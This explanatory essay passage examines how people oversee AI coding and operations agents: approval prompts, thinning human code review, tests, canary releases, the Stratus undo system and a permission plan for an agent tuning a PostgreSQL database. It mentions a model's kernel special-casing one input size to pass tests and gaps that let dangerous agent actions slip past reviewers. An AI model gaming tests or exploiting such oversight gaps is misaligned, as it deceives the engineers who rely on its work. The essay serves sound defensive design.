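Many users have stopped approving individual steps, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Users can still watch the agent without approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong.

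Approval works best when the request contains enough information to judge it. At PocketOS, the deletion request identified the volume only by a number, so a tired engineer could easily have approved it without realising that the volume held live data. An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that each look reasonable. A plan shows the purpose and the whole sequence. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but many of those rejections are surely about design rather than danger, and Anthropic hasn't reported how often people notice a dangerous step.

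Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its own results suggest that asking for approval less often won't be enough, since the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Approval requests should also state what will change, what could go wrong and how to reverse it.

### Review of the finished work

Reviewers can judge a finished change as a whole, but they need time to read it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) merged per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

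| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an automatic tool | 19% | 84% |

Each active developer thus produced 2.09 times as many pull requests. The company also had more developers, so the total rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. If the totals and percentages start from the same period, about nine times as many pull requests got no human review as before (3.1 × 32/11).

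The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. These figures are weak evidence that quality held up, because review had become more lenient and a revert happens only if someone notices a fault and traces it to a particular change. A setting that makes a service 5% slower, or a kernel that gives slightly wrong answers on long inputs, may never be reverted. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company makes customer-support software, so the results may not apply to kernels or cloud infrastructure.

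Code in open-source projects also gets little review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the number of human comments per thousand changed lines fell even for code with no detected use of AI. Reviewers may therefore be paying less attention to all code, including code that people wrote.

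After a series of outages in 2026, Amazon began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. An internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes. Amazon disputes this. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, the company says that only one incident involved AI tools directly and that faulty AI-written code was not the root cause.

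Requiring senior engineers to review junior engineers' code may well catch mistakes that the juniors miss, but it gives more work to the people with the least time. If eight junior engineers double their output, the one senior engineer who reviews it has to read as much code as sixteen used to write. One recommendation is to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, which would leave reviewers more time for the dangerous ones.

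### Code that no person wrote

Careful review also requires someone who understands the code. Many companies have no one who could check a GPU kernel, let alone a whole engine like VibeServe's, even with plenty of time.

There is little evidence on whether people can maintain such code. He et al. cite a controlled experiment that found no extra difficulty when developers later changed code written with AI help. They also cite a study in which AI assistants weakened developers' understanding of their code and their sense of responsibility for it. In both studies, AI assisted human programmers, so neither shows what happens when an agent writes all the code.

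Tests can partly replace human review of code if someone can specify exactly what the code should do. This is easier for a kernel than for most programs, because a slow, simple version can supply the right answer for any input. The owner can keep the simple version and the tests, and ask an agent to replace the fast kernel when the chip changes. If the fast kernel fails in service, the simple version may be able to take over at lower speed.

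Tests still cover only a sample of what can happen. Someone reading the code of GPT-5.5's false ReLU kernel could immediately spot the special case for one input size, but a test would reveal it only if an input of that size contained negative numbers.

Faults that depend on timing are harder to detect. Infer-forge's developers, writing for LMSYS, found that their fast but faulty kernel had a race, in which the result depends on which of several parallel operations finishes first. If a race spoils one run in 10,000, a thousand test runs have about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). An expert reading the code might notice that one operation fails to wait for another, but experts overlook races too.

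Tests are a poorer substitute for human review when an agent changes a deployment or a database, because nobody can list everything the change should leave alone. A second agent can explain unfamiliar code, but the explanation may be wrong. A company could check its staff's understanding by asking an engineer to predict the effect of a small change, or to make a small repair without the agent. If nobody can do this, the company will depend on an agent during an outage.

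### Release to a few users first

Some faults appear only when real users arrive. Engineers limit the damage with a canary release, in which they send about 1% of traffic to the new version and compare it with the old version over the same period. If the results are good, they raise the share in steps. Otherwise, they send everyone back to the old version. Infer-forge's release tasks follow this pattern, with an approval before the canary and a choice afterward between expanding the release or rolling it back.

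A short canary test, in which the new version gets a small share of the traffic, can give false reassurance about rare faults. Suppose a service handles 100 requests per second and the new version fails on one request in 10,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the engineers need about 30,000 requests. That takes five minutes with all the traffic, but more than eight hours with 1% of it.

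The canary is more useful for severe faults. If every request to the new version fails and the engineers need ten minutes to switch back, a full release loses 60,000 requests and a canary loses 600.

A canary release can miss faults that occur only under full load, or that build up slowly, such as a program using a little more memory every day. It also can't contain the damage if both versions write to the same database, because corrupt records from the new version will reach users of the old one. Monitoring can only detect what someone has chosen to measure. The company also has to run two versions at once and keep someone available to respond to alarms.

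### Undoing a repair

A canary helps when the old version still works. During an outage, the agent may have to change the damaged live system directly. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the agent system of the same name undoes its failed repairs. SREGym later tested that system with newer models.

Stratus measures how bad the state *s* of a service is with a severity score,

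μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L,

where *A* is the number of alerts, *V* the number of violated service promises, *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* are positive. A complete crash has infinite severity. Each repair attempt then has three steps:

1. Stratus records the current state.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands, while no other agent may change the system.
3. Stratus measures the severity again. It keeps the changes if severity has not risen, and otherwise reverses them, starting with the last.

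Stratus is designed to reject commands it can't undo, or to replace them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. If undo always works, no attempt can leave severity higher than it was when the repair began, because Stratus undoes any attempt that raises it.

This guarantee doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, and users could notice the rise. The score also ignores anything that doesn't affect alerts, service promises or machines. A repair that silently corrupts customers' records could therefore count as an improvement.

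With GPT-4o, Stratus solved 9 of the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, compared with 6 for the best of the other agents. It solved 2 when limited to one attempt per problem, and 3 when it could retry but not undo its failed attempts. This is good evidence that undo made the retries useful, though 13 problems is a small sample. The full system, with retries and undo, averaged 812 seconds per problem, compared with 73 for the single-attempt version.

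Stratus also solved nine of ITBench's repair problems, but it solved eight of them only through the restarts that SREGym's developers criticised. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), the evidence for rollback and related safeguards for agents comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

Undoing an agent's changes to a system can't reverse effects outside it, such as an email that a customer has read, a payment to a stranger or a leaked password. Changes also become harder to undo as time passes. If a shop restores last night's database, it loses today's orders unless it has kept a separate record of them. Access limits and approval requirements matter most for actions that are hard to undo, because they apply before the damage is done.

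Engineers can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible by delaying it, as Railway now does with deleted volumes. A program can also hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, or hide a deleted record for a month before erasing it.

### An agent tunes a live database

Suppose an online shop's PostgreSQL database is slow at busy times, and the shop asks an agent to tune it. The agent needs different permissions at each stage:

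| Stage | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | Read performance statistics from the live database | Read customer tables or change anything |
| Experiment | Change anything on a copy with invented customer data | Connect to the live system or exceed a fixed budget |
| Propose | Submit new values with the old ones and the test results | Approve its own proposal |
| Apply | Ask a small program to set the approved values | See the program's credential |
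| Monitor | Read measurements and request the old values | Try new values |

Infer-forge divides the work similarly. Its agents investigate production faults with read-only access and pass any necessary change to a separate task. A person has to approve high-risk actions.

Even read-only access carries some risk. PostgreSQL's statistics can include the text of recent queries, which may contain customers' names, and a badly written query can slow the shop down. The shop should therefore limit what the agent can see and how long its queries can run. On the copy, the agent needs no approval for individual steps because its mistakes there do little harm, so the engineer can focus on the final proposal.

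The small program first applies the approved values to one replica, a second server that keeps a copy of the live data and answers some of the customers' read requests. If the replica performs well, the program applies the values to the main server too. It restores the old values if errors, waiting times or memory use exceed a limit.

Suppose the agent proposes raising work_mem, the memory that PostgreSQL allows for each sorting operation, from 4 MB to 256 MB. This works well on the copy, which has 20 connections. The live server has 64 GB of memory and 300 connections, which could need 75 GB if they all sort data at once. An engineer reviewing the proposal can catch this by multiplying the new limit by the number of connections. If she doesn't, the change may still pass on the replica, which handles less traffic, and the memory alarm on the main server becomes the last protection.

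The agent might also propose removing an index, a structure that speeds up searches, because no query used it during the test. The shop may need it for a report at the end of the month, long after the engineers have stopped watching the change closely. Rebuilding an index on a large table can take hours. The small program shouldn't be able to remove indexes, so that an engineer has to do it after checking who uses them.

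Turning off synchronous_commit is more dangerous because it makes the measurements look better. PostgreSQL can then confirm an order before saving it to disk. The shop responds faster, but a crash can erase the most recent orders. Neither the speed test nor the replica would reveal the problem. An engineer who knows the setting could reject the change, but an access limit is more dependable. Since version 15, PostgreSQL has let an administrator grant the right to change individual settings for the whole server. The shop can grant its program that right for work_mem and withhold it for synchronous_commit. The grant doesn't restrict the values, so the program itself has to reject a work_mem of 256 MB.
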